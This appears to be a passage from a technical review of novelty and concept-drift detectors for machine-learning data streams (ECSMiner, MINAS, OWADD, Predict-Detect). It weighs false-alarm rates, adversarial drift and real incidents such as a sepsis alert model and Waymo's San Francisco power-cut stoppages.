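q-NSC(x) = (D_known − D_buffer) / max(D_known, D_buffer)

D_buffer is the average distance from x to its q nearest neighbours in the buffer. D_known is the average distance from x to its q nearest neighbours in the closest known class. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a positive score means x is closer to other buffered inputs than to any known class. The table gives three examples with q = 3.

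| Buffered input | Distances to buffered inputs | Distances to the closest known class | q-NSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a compact new group | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 | (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75 |
| Isolated noise | 10, 12, 14 | 5, 6, 7 | (6 − 12)/12 = −0.50 |
| Edge of a known class | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4 | (3 − 5)/5 = −0.40 |

Masud and colleagues set q to 50. ECSMiner flags a new class when more than 50 buffered inputs have a positive score for each of the six classifiers. To save time, it clusters the buffer and scores whole clusters. It replaces D_known with the distance from the buffered cluster's centre to that of the nearest known cluster, and D_buffer with the mean distance of the buffered cluster's inputs from its centre.

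The system must assign each input a class within T_c further inputs, and the true label arrives after T_l inputs. T_c has to be shorter than T_l, because otherwise the user could wait for the label. The main tests set T_c to 400 and T_l to 1,000. A longer T_c reduced the number of missed inputs from new classes. A longer T_l increased errors because the classifiers were more out of date.

The delay depends on how common the new class is. If every input belongs to it, ECSMiner needs 51 inputs. If only 5% do, collecting 51 members takes about 1,020 inputs. By then, about 31 of them will have passed the 400-input limit and been assigned to a known class, and the first true labels will be arriving. The buffer drops inputs after 2,000 further arrivals. A class that makes up 2% of the stream has only about 40 members in that time, so ECSMiner would often miss it.

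### Error rates in two sets of tests

Masud and colleagues tested ECSMiner on a synthetic stream with 20 classes and two real data sets, one of network connections with 22 types of attack and one of forest types. With decision trees as classifiers, it missed 0.0%, 1.0% and 0.2% of the inputs from new classes, respectively, and wrongly reported 0.02%, 0.9% and 3.0% of the inputs from known classes as new. An older detector, OLINDDA, missed 26.5%, 13.2% and 30.7% of the inputs from new classes in its better configuration.

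A later test of ECSMiner found far higher miss rates. Parker and Khan (2015), in *Detecting and Tracking Concept Class Drift and Emergence*, compared it with their own system, SluiceBox. Khan also worked on ECSMiner, so simple misuse of the software is a less likely explanation for the higher rates.

| Data | Missed, original test | Missed, later test with all labels | Missed, later test with 0.1% of labels |
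|---|---|---|---|
| Forest types | 0.2% | 45.3% | 89.5% |
| Network attacks | 1.0% | 67.2% | 96.6% |

The false-alarm rates with all labels were 3.8% and 4.2%, so raising fewer alarms does not alone explain why ECSMiner missed new classes. Differences in the data may explain some of the gap. Parker and Khan used 4.9 million network records, ten times as many as in the original test. Masud and colleagues had also rearranged the forest data so that each chunk contained two or three classes and new ones appeared at random. SluiceBox did not solve the problem either. On the forest data with all labels, its fully online version missed 49.0% and had a false-alarm rate of 23.1%.

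### Whether the tests contained an extreme shift

For shifts that affect every feature, the MD3 paper recommends the ECSMiner paper and *An adaptive ensemble classifier for mining concept drifting data streams* (Farid, Zhang and colleagues, 2013). ECSMiner's tests support this recommendation only indirectly.

ECSMiner raised no false alarms on one of Masud and colleagues' synthetic streams, which contained drift but no new classes. However, the drift changed only the rule that assigned labels, by adjusting the weights of 20% of the features, while the inputs stayed evenly spread over the same range. Because ECSMiner detects new classes by comparing the positions of inputs, this result is weak evidence that it can distinguish drift from novelty.

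The other synthetic stream is more relevant because each class had its own mean and spread, so a new class could differ from the known ones in most or all of its 40 features. But known classes drifted in only some features and at a steady rate, so the stream included no sudden shift of a known class in every feature. Masud and colleagues also scaled each feature between 0 and 1 over the whole stream, which is impossible in live use because nobody knows the future extremes. A faulty reading a thousand times above the old maximum would be easy to detect unless the software capped it at 1.

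Farid and colleagues combine an ensemble of classifiers with clusters, and assign a point to a new class if it is well separated from the existing clusters. They used real benchmark data from a public repository. In their abstract, they report good results for new classes and drift but do not mention a shift in every feature. The recommendation is therefore based more on how the two methods work than on a direct test.

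### Where waiting for a group fails

The earlier example with 20 features shows how ECSMiner would respond to an extreme shift, assuming for simplicity that one cluster represents each class. The fault moves class A's inputs to +3 in every feature, about 10 units from class B's centre. The farthest of 1,000 training inputs in B is only about 6.7 from that centre, so nearly all the shifted inputs enter the buffer. Their centre is 8.9 from B's, their mean distance from their own centre is 4.4, and the score is about 0.5. Half of all inputs come from class A, so ECSMiner would report a new class after about 102 inputs. It would be wrong to call class A's shifted inputs a new class, but the size of the shift would justify an alarm.

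A shift that spreads the inputs out is harder to confirm as a new group. Suppose a faulty update multiplies every reading by ten and only class B inputs are arriving. Their centre is 40 units from B's old centre, but their mean distance from their own centre has grown to 44, so the score is −0.09. ECSMiner would reject the group at first and, once the time limit expired, label these extreme inputs as a known class. With more of them in the buffer, smaller clusters could eventually produce a positive score.

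If a fault shifts inputs in unrelated directions, they may never form a group. Inputs displaced by 10 units in random directions are about 14 units from one another but only 11 from typical members of the known class, which gives a score of −0.2. Sethi and Kantardzic make this objection to all clustering-based stream detectors, which can only find changes that appear as a new cluster or region. They add that these detectors rely on distances, which work poorly when the data has many dimensions or binary features.

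In the example, when the 980 irrelevant features are added, about nine in ten of the shifted inputs fall inside B's cluster and never reach the buffer. For the rest, the centres are still about 8.9 apart, but the mean distance from the group's own centre is about 32, so the score falls from 0.5 to about −0.7 although the fault has not changed.

The alarm can come before confirmation, however. An operator could receive a warning about the first input that enters the buffer and later use the group score to decide whether to add a class. This would remove the delay and catch scattered inputs, but the operator would also receive warnings about isolated noise, which the buffer was meant to filter out.

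### Other ways to sort the buffer

OLINDDA, published in 2007, assumes there is only one normal class. It represents that class with clusters and periodically groups the inputs that fall outside them. It classifies each sufficiently compact group as either an extension of the normal class or a novelty. According to Masud and colleagues, OLINDDA draws a single sphere around normal data and requires a new class to be at least as dense as the normal one, so it misses sparse new classes.

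DETECTNOD (2010) uses a discrete cosine transform to store a compact description of each known cluster. It groups the inputs that fall outside these clusters and labels each group as drift or novelty depending on how similar it is to them.

MINAS represents every known class with up to 100 small clusters and can run without any labels after its initial training. It accepts a group from the buffer if the group has enough members and is compact compared with its distance from the nearest known cluster. If that distance is below a second threshold, MINAS treats the group as drift and makes it an extension of the known class. Otherwise, it treats the group as novel and gives it a new label. Unlike ECSMiner, MINAS can give several new groups different labels before an expert has named them.

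The second threshold is difficult to set. On a synthetic stream with 40 features, MINAS began to misclassify new classes as extensions of known ones after about 100,000 inputs. A version of ECSMiner that de Faria and colleagues modified to run without labels avoided this error because it never classifies anything as an extension, but it produced many more new labels. MINAS can also be slow, because in its main configuration it waits for 2,000 unfamiliar inputs before it looks for groups.

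*AnyNovel* addresses new groups that appear between known classes, such as an unfamiliar everyday activity in motion sensor data. A detector that draws one boundary around all the known classes may miss such a group because it can fall inside the boundary. *AnyNovel* instead puts a flexible zone around each cluster to allow for drift. It flags a new class only when the data lie outside all these zones and keep moving away from every known class.

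Old classes that return cause another kind of false alarm. ECSMiner's six classifiers cover only about 12,000 labelled inputs, so if a class is absent for longer than that, ECSMiner can report it as new when it returns. MINAS moves unused clusters to a separate "sleep memory" and checks new groups against it, so it can recognise a returning class. However, this memory grows and takes longer to search.

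### A recent detector with learned features

A neural network can reduce many features to a few informative numbers before a detector looks for unfamiliar inputs. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) introduces the Open World Autoencoding Drift Detector (OWADD), which reduces each input to one number, the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. OWADD needs no labels, even for its initial training.

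OWADD uses two copies of the autoencoder. The first monitors drift by comparing random samples of recent errors with stored ones in 15 statistical tests. If more than 30% of the tests find a significant increase, it reports drift and retrains on the new data. The second copy stays fixed until someone confirms a new class. OWADD estimates how common each size of error was in the initial data and flags individual inputs whose errors fall in a rare range, without waiting for a group to form.

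Komorniczak tested the method on synthetic streams with 50 features. The table shows the results for streams in which five new classes appeared one after another, with weak or strong separation between classes. The confidence method flags an input when a neural classifier gives its most likely class a probability below 90%.

| Method | New inputs caught, weak separation | False alarms, weak separation | New inputs caught, strong separation | False alarms, strong separation |
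|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECSMiner | 47.3% | 26.9% | 99.6% | 31.4% |
| MINAS | 5.8% | 3.0% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Low confidence | 47.1% | 30.5% | 57.9% | 3.1% |
| OWADD | 42.1% | 19.2% | 92.1% | 15.7% |

Even with strong separation, the confidence method missed more than 40% of the new inputs, which fits the earlier evidence that classifiers can be confident far from their training data. OWADD caught most of the new inputs but raised many false alarms. In a batch of 200 inputs with 40 from a new class, it would flag about 37 of the 40 correctly and 25 other inputs by mistake. MINAS would flag about 32 correctly and only 5 by mistake, so it might be more useful to an operator who has to check every alarm.

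The comparison puts ECSMiner at a disadvantage because it normally relies on regular updates, while Komorniczak gave the methods labels only for the first batch and did not update them afterwards. The streams in this experiment also had no drift in the known classes. A separate experiment included sudden drift, but it counted the arrival of a new class as another kind of drift. Neither experiment measured how often OWADD confuses a new class with drift in the known classes.

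Reducing each input to a single reconstruction error saves memory and avoids comparing distances in 50 dimensions, but it discards the direction in which the input differs. OWADD therefore cannot distinguish two unrelated faults with the same error, or check whether the flagged inputs resemble one another. A 2025 method by Shang, Zhang and Lu is also meant to detect both drift and new classes but, as Komorniczak notes, it analyses the original features. It keeps the direction but still has to compare distances in many dimensions.

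## The case for a separate detector in rare operating conditions

Engineers tune a general monitor to the changes they see often, and set its threshold so that ordinary variation rarely triggers it. Such a monitor can miss a shift that affects every feature, as MD3 does. The argument for a separate detector is that these shifts are rare but very damaging, and that they move inputs unusually far from the training data. A detector built only for this case can therefore use an extremely strict threshold and almost never raise false alarms. This argument works well on idealised data, but on real data it depends on how far normal readings occasionally stray and on what causes the shift.

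### False alarms when extreme inputs are rare

If a share r of all inputs is extreme, the detector catches a share d of them and its false-alarm rate is a, then:

false alarms per true alarm = a(1 − r) / (d · r)

Suppose one input in 100,000 is extreme. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector that catches every extreme input still raises about 100 false alarms for each true one. At one reading per second, that is a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

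False alarms can outnumber true ones even for events much more common than rare operating conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluates a model on 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. The model flagged 62% of the sepsis cases and raised no alert in 87.6% of the other stays, but it produced six false alerts for every true one.

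Getting 100 false alarms for every real one could be acceptable if missing an extreme input would be worse than checking all of them. But this assumes that people keep checking. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a sepsis model in 2023, partly because of alert fatigue and workload.

The table shows the effect of a stricter threshold in the earlier example with 20 independent features, where a fault moves class A's inputs beyond class B's mean of +1. The last column assumes that the fault moves them to +3 and that one input in 100,000 is extreme.

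| False-alarm rate | Threshold for squared distance | Caught if class A moves to +3 | Caught if class A moves to +2 | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 45.3 | over 99.9% | 29% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 52.4 | 99.8% | 13% | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 65.4 | 97.6% | 2% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 77.6 | 89% | 0.2% | 0.001 |

The threshold only has to rise from 45.3 to 65.4 to make false alarms a thousand times rarer, because very large distances are extremely unlikely when the features follow a bell curve. Inputs moved to +3 have an average squared distance of 100, so the detector still catches nearly all of them, with about one false alarm for every ten true alarms.

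The strict threshold catches almost none of the inputs moved to +2, so it can supplement a general monitor but not replace it. Unlike a margin monitor, a single distance-based detector could serve both purposes, triggering a routine check above 45.3 and an immediate response above 65.4.

### Whether a one-in-a-million threshold works on real data

Real data often contain more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. Suppose all 20 readings are sometimes slightly more spread out than usual and sometimes slightly less. A standard model for this is the multivariate t-distribution, here with 30 degrees of freedom and the same means and variances as before. A single feature still looks almost normally distributed, with 0.4% of its readings more than three standard deviations from the mean instead of 0.3%.

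But the squared distance now exceeds 65.4 for about one in 1,000 normal inputs instead of one in a million, because the 20 readings tend to become extreme together. The detector again raises about 100 false alarms for each true one. Raising the threshold to about 134 would restore the one-in-a-million rate, but the detector would then miss more than nine in ten of the shifted inputs.

Engineers can set the threshold from data instead of a formula, but a conformal p-value of one in a million requires 999,999 calibration scores. The threshold then depends on the single most unusual score, and about 5% of engineers who calibrate this way would get an actual false-alarm rate above three in a million.

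Checking the result takes even longer. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most one in a million, an engineer needs about three million independent normal inputs with no false alarms. At one reading per minute, collecting them takes nearly six years. Readings taken a minute apart also resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent readings.

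If an extreme condition lasts for several readings, a detector can instead require two alarms in a row at the 0.1% threshold. If false alarms were independent, the chance of two in a row would be one in a million, and the detector would still catch more than 99.8% of the shifted pairs in the example. An engineer could check the 0.1% rate with a few thousand normal inputs. But normal conditions that cause false alarms, such as a plant start-up, also tend to last, so one false alarm would probably be followed by another. The rule would also miss a single extreme input.

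A stricter threshold also misses more shifted inputs when features vary together, since even the 0.1% threshold missed nearly all of them in the correlated version of the example.

### When an attacker chooses the shift

A shift that almost never happens by accident can become common once an attacker discovers that it works. False alarms then matter less because a larger share of alarms are real, but the attacker can also choose a shift that the detector misses. In the 20-feature example, an attacker who gives class A inputs the typical values of class B evades both the classifier and any distance limit.

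In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) try to prevent this by limiting what an attacker can learn from the classifier's outputs. In their example, legitimate inputs have the values (1, 1) and malicious ones (0, 0). If the classifier uses both features, an attacker who sends enough test inputs will learn to copy (1, 1) exactly. If it uses only the first, it accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the attacker cannot discover that the second feature matters.

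The Predict-Detect system ranks the features by how well they separate the classes and assigns them alternately to two models. The prediction model produces the outputs users see, while the detection model stays hidden. The system works like MD3, including the label check after an alarm, but tracks how often the two models disagree instead of the margin density.

Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on four data sets with a simulated attacker. The attacker sent probes to the classifier, built attacks from the inputs it accepted and discarded those that seemed likely to fall in an uncertain region. Each stream had 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious, and the attack began halfway through. The table shows average accuracy over the whole stream. The Predict-Detect results are for the version that redistributes the features when it retrains.

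| Data | No updating | MD3 | Predict-Detect | Monitor with every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing websites | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

MD3 detected none of the four attacks. Sethi and Kantardzic designed the attacker to avoid uncertain regions, so this result was likely, but it confirms that someone can exploit MD3's weakness without knowing the classifier's internals. Predict-Detect detected all four while requesting labels for only 2.5% of the inputs.

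In longer streams with five successive attacks, MD3 detected two on the phishing data, two on the digits, and none on the other data sets. Predict-Detect reported five drifts on every data set. A version that kept the same hidden features after retraining raised up to seven alarms for the five attacks. Its advantage is that it never exposes those features to a returning attacker.

Predict-Detect needs two separate groups of features that can each predict the class well. Sethi and Kantardzic found such groups in the five cybersecurity data sets they examined. Of the two models that each used one group, the weaker was at most 4.2 percentage points less accurate than a model that used all the features.

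The system also depends on the attacker leaving some of the hidden features unchanged, whereas an accidental fault may change them all. In the 20-feature example, two models with ten features each would both assign the shifted class A inputs to class B, so they would not disagree more often. A strict distance threshold would detect that fault. But if an attacker changed only ten features of a class A input to match class B, that threshold would detect only about 15% of the attacks, while the two models would usually disagree. A system that faces both accidents and attackers could therefore use both methods.

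### A sepsis alert switched off in 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used early-warning system, after nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts at Michigan and three other health systems in the week three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case and the week three weeks after it. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients who triggered an alert grew from 9% to 21%.

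Wong and colleagues suggest that the share rose because hospitals cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. They did not measure the model's accuracy, so the additional alerts may have been correct. But they point out that hospitals designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections, and these may not suit patients with COVID-19.

Their account of the pause mentions no automatic monitor. A novelty detector that examined single patients might not have helped much, since many of the new patients probably had readings that also occur in other severe illnesses. A drift monitor would have had a much clearer signal. In the eight weeks before the week of the first case, the share of patients with alerts averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points between weeks. The share was 10.6% one week after the week of the first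 case and 15.2% two weeks after.

A limit of three standard deviations would have triggered an alarm at 10.6%. Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, so this monitor might have given one to two weeks' notice. This estimate uses averages over 24 hospitals. The weekly share at a single hospital would be noisier, which would delay the alarm or require a higher limit.

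### Driverless cars in a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights over a wide area. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. As the power cut continued, they sent so many requests that answers came late, and waiting cars blocked the streets. Waymo eventually suspended the service and instructed the cars to pull over.

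The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that people had to retrieve vehicles manually in at least 63 cases and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. It also says more than 1,500 taxis stalled, but this seems to be the number of stoppages, not cars. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports 1,593 stoppages based on Waymo's data and cites a company statement that just over 800 cars entered the affected area. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants.

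None of these accounts mentions a separate novelty detector, but the cars' requests for confirmation served a similar purpose. The cars had already detected that they needed help, so a more sensitive detector would only have added requests to the queue. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025).

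The number of requests became a problem because they had a common cause. Suppose each request takes one minute and all 70 assistants are available. If 800 cars each send a request every ten minutes, 80 arrive per minute and the backlog grows by ten a minute. A company that plans its staffing for independent requests will have too few people when one event affects the whole fleet. According to an analysis by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, clearing the cars that blocked one another may also require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

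A drift monitor for the whole fleet could have detected the surge in requests as a single event. Operators could then have made one decision for all the cars, such as stopping new trips. Waymo's first software change after the incident has a similar aim. It gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

### Monitoring an approved operating domain

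Aviation regulators approach rare conditions by asking developers to define the normal ones. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its 2024 guidance, requires each machine-learning component to have an operational design domain, a definition of the conditions in which the component may operate. Stefani (2026) explains that an applicant must also demonstrate the "completeness" of this domain.

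Some limits on operating conditions are easy to monitor. If a camera system may operate only in daylight and above a certain altitude, ordinary software can check both conditions without learning from data. But these checks cover only the conditions someone thought to list. A cracked lens may violate none of them, and an unusual combination of permitted conditions may be missing from the training data. A novelty detector could help detect both problems.

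In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) proposed questions that authorities could ask developers, including how they detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment, and whether their tests cover abnormal conditions and edge cases. The paper does not prescribe a monitoring method, so a novelty detector could be part of an answer, but the questions are not evidence that such detectors work in flight.

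EASA's 2024 guidance also limits the initial use of supervised learning, which trains models on labelled examples, to components below the two highest assurance levels. According to the guidance, some risk may remain when engineers cannot fully explain how a model works, and separate measures may be needed to reduce it. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed update for consultation that covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

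### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor for a safety-critical classifier should look for wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. They brightened photographs until a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected all of these brighter images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. A perfect novelty detector would also accept any familiar image that the classifier gets wrong.

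To measure the difference, they simulated a perfect novelty detector in 54 tests, each pairing one of two networks with one of 27 sets of unfamiliar images. In 18 of the tests, the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes. In most of these, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them on familiar images. It missed a larger share of errors when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar classes, and it rejected many correct answers.

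The frequency of different errors in live use supports their position even more strongly. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of familiar inputs wrong and one input in 100,000 is extreme. For each extreme input there are about 5,000 ordinary errors, and even a perfect novelty detector would catch none of them. The Epic Sepsis Model is again an example. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, it had learned to recognise doctors' suspicions rather than the illness itself. A novelty detector would not have revealed this weakness, because it affected ordinary patients.

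*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, also counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong answers and accepts correct ones, however familiar the inputs are. This definition is practical because researchers can apply it to any labelled test set without first deciding which inputs count as unfamiliar.

Supporters of novelty detection can reply that the number of errors does not measure the harm they cause. The 5,000 ordinary errors are spread over time, and a well-designed system already allows for them. An extreme shift can make half the answers wrong at once, during an accident. Guérin and colleagues also accept that for new classes, every alarm is correct, because the classifier has no correct answer to give. The steam line break in the reactor simulation was a case of this kind.

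An error monitor is also difficult to test on conditions that have never occurred. Engineers can measure how well it finds errors in their labelled data, but that data may include no extreme shifts. A monitor that uses the classifier's confidence could catch familiar errors but miss those far from the training data, where confidence can rise. Distance from the training data is then a useful warning, though it does not prove the classifier's answer is wrong.

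Guérin and colleagues note that most novelty detectors can also serve as error monitors without modification, and that the two uses differ mainly in how researchers evaluate them. To improve detectors for both uses, they suggest fitting them only to training inputs that the classifier labels correctly. In their tests with one simple detector, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

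### Responding to an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system has something safer to do than carry on. It can withhold the classifier's answer and ask a person, use a simpler rule that does not depend on the classifier, or move to a safe state. Each option has drawbacks. If the detector rejects many correct answers, people lose the benefit of the classifier, and a car that stops as a precaution may block an ambulance.

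The response to an alarm also has to work under the conditions that caused it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. A car that can request help only over a mobile network may be unable to do so when it needs help most. EASA's proposed questions include whether the role expected of a person is realistic in abnormal operations. To answer that, a developer would have to test the response with many alarms arriving at once.

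Retraining should usually wait until someone has found the cause of the shift. If a software fault multiplies every sensor reading by ten, a classifier retrained on those readings may appear to recover, but normal readings will be unfamiliar to it once an engineer repairs the fault. In this case it is better to repair the input than to retrain. A lasting change in the population may justify retraining.

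Several monitors can run side by side, as the two tests in WATCH do, and seeing which ones raise an alarm helps to identify the cause. In the table, the novelty detector is strict and checks single inputs, and the drift monitor checks unlabelled inputs in batches.

| Novelty detector | Drift monitor | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | No alarm | A brief fault or a very unusual case | Withhold that answer and check the input |
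| Many alarms | Alarm | An extreme shift with a common cause | Switch the whole system to its fallback and look for the cause |
| No alarm | Alarm | A changed mixture of familiar inputs, as probably happened with the sepsis alerts | Label a sample and measure accuracy |
| No alarm | No alarm | No change, or one that unlabelled inputs cannot reveal | Continue labelling a few random inputs |

An alarm from either the drift monitor or the novelty detector should be enough to start a response, since a system that required both would miss isolated extreme inputs and respond late to an extreme shift. Under this rule, the false alarms of both monitors add up, but a strict novelty detector contributes few if its actual false-alarm rate matches the intended one. At one reading per minute, a rate of one in a million means about one false alarm every two years.
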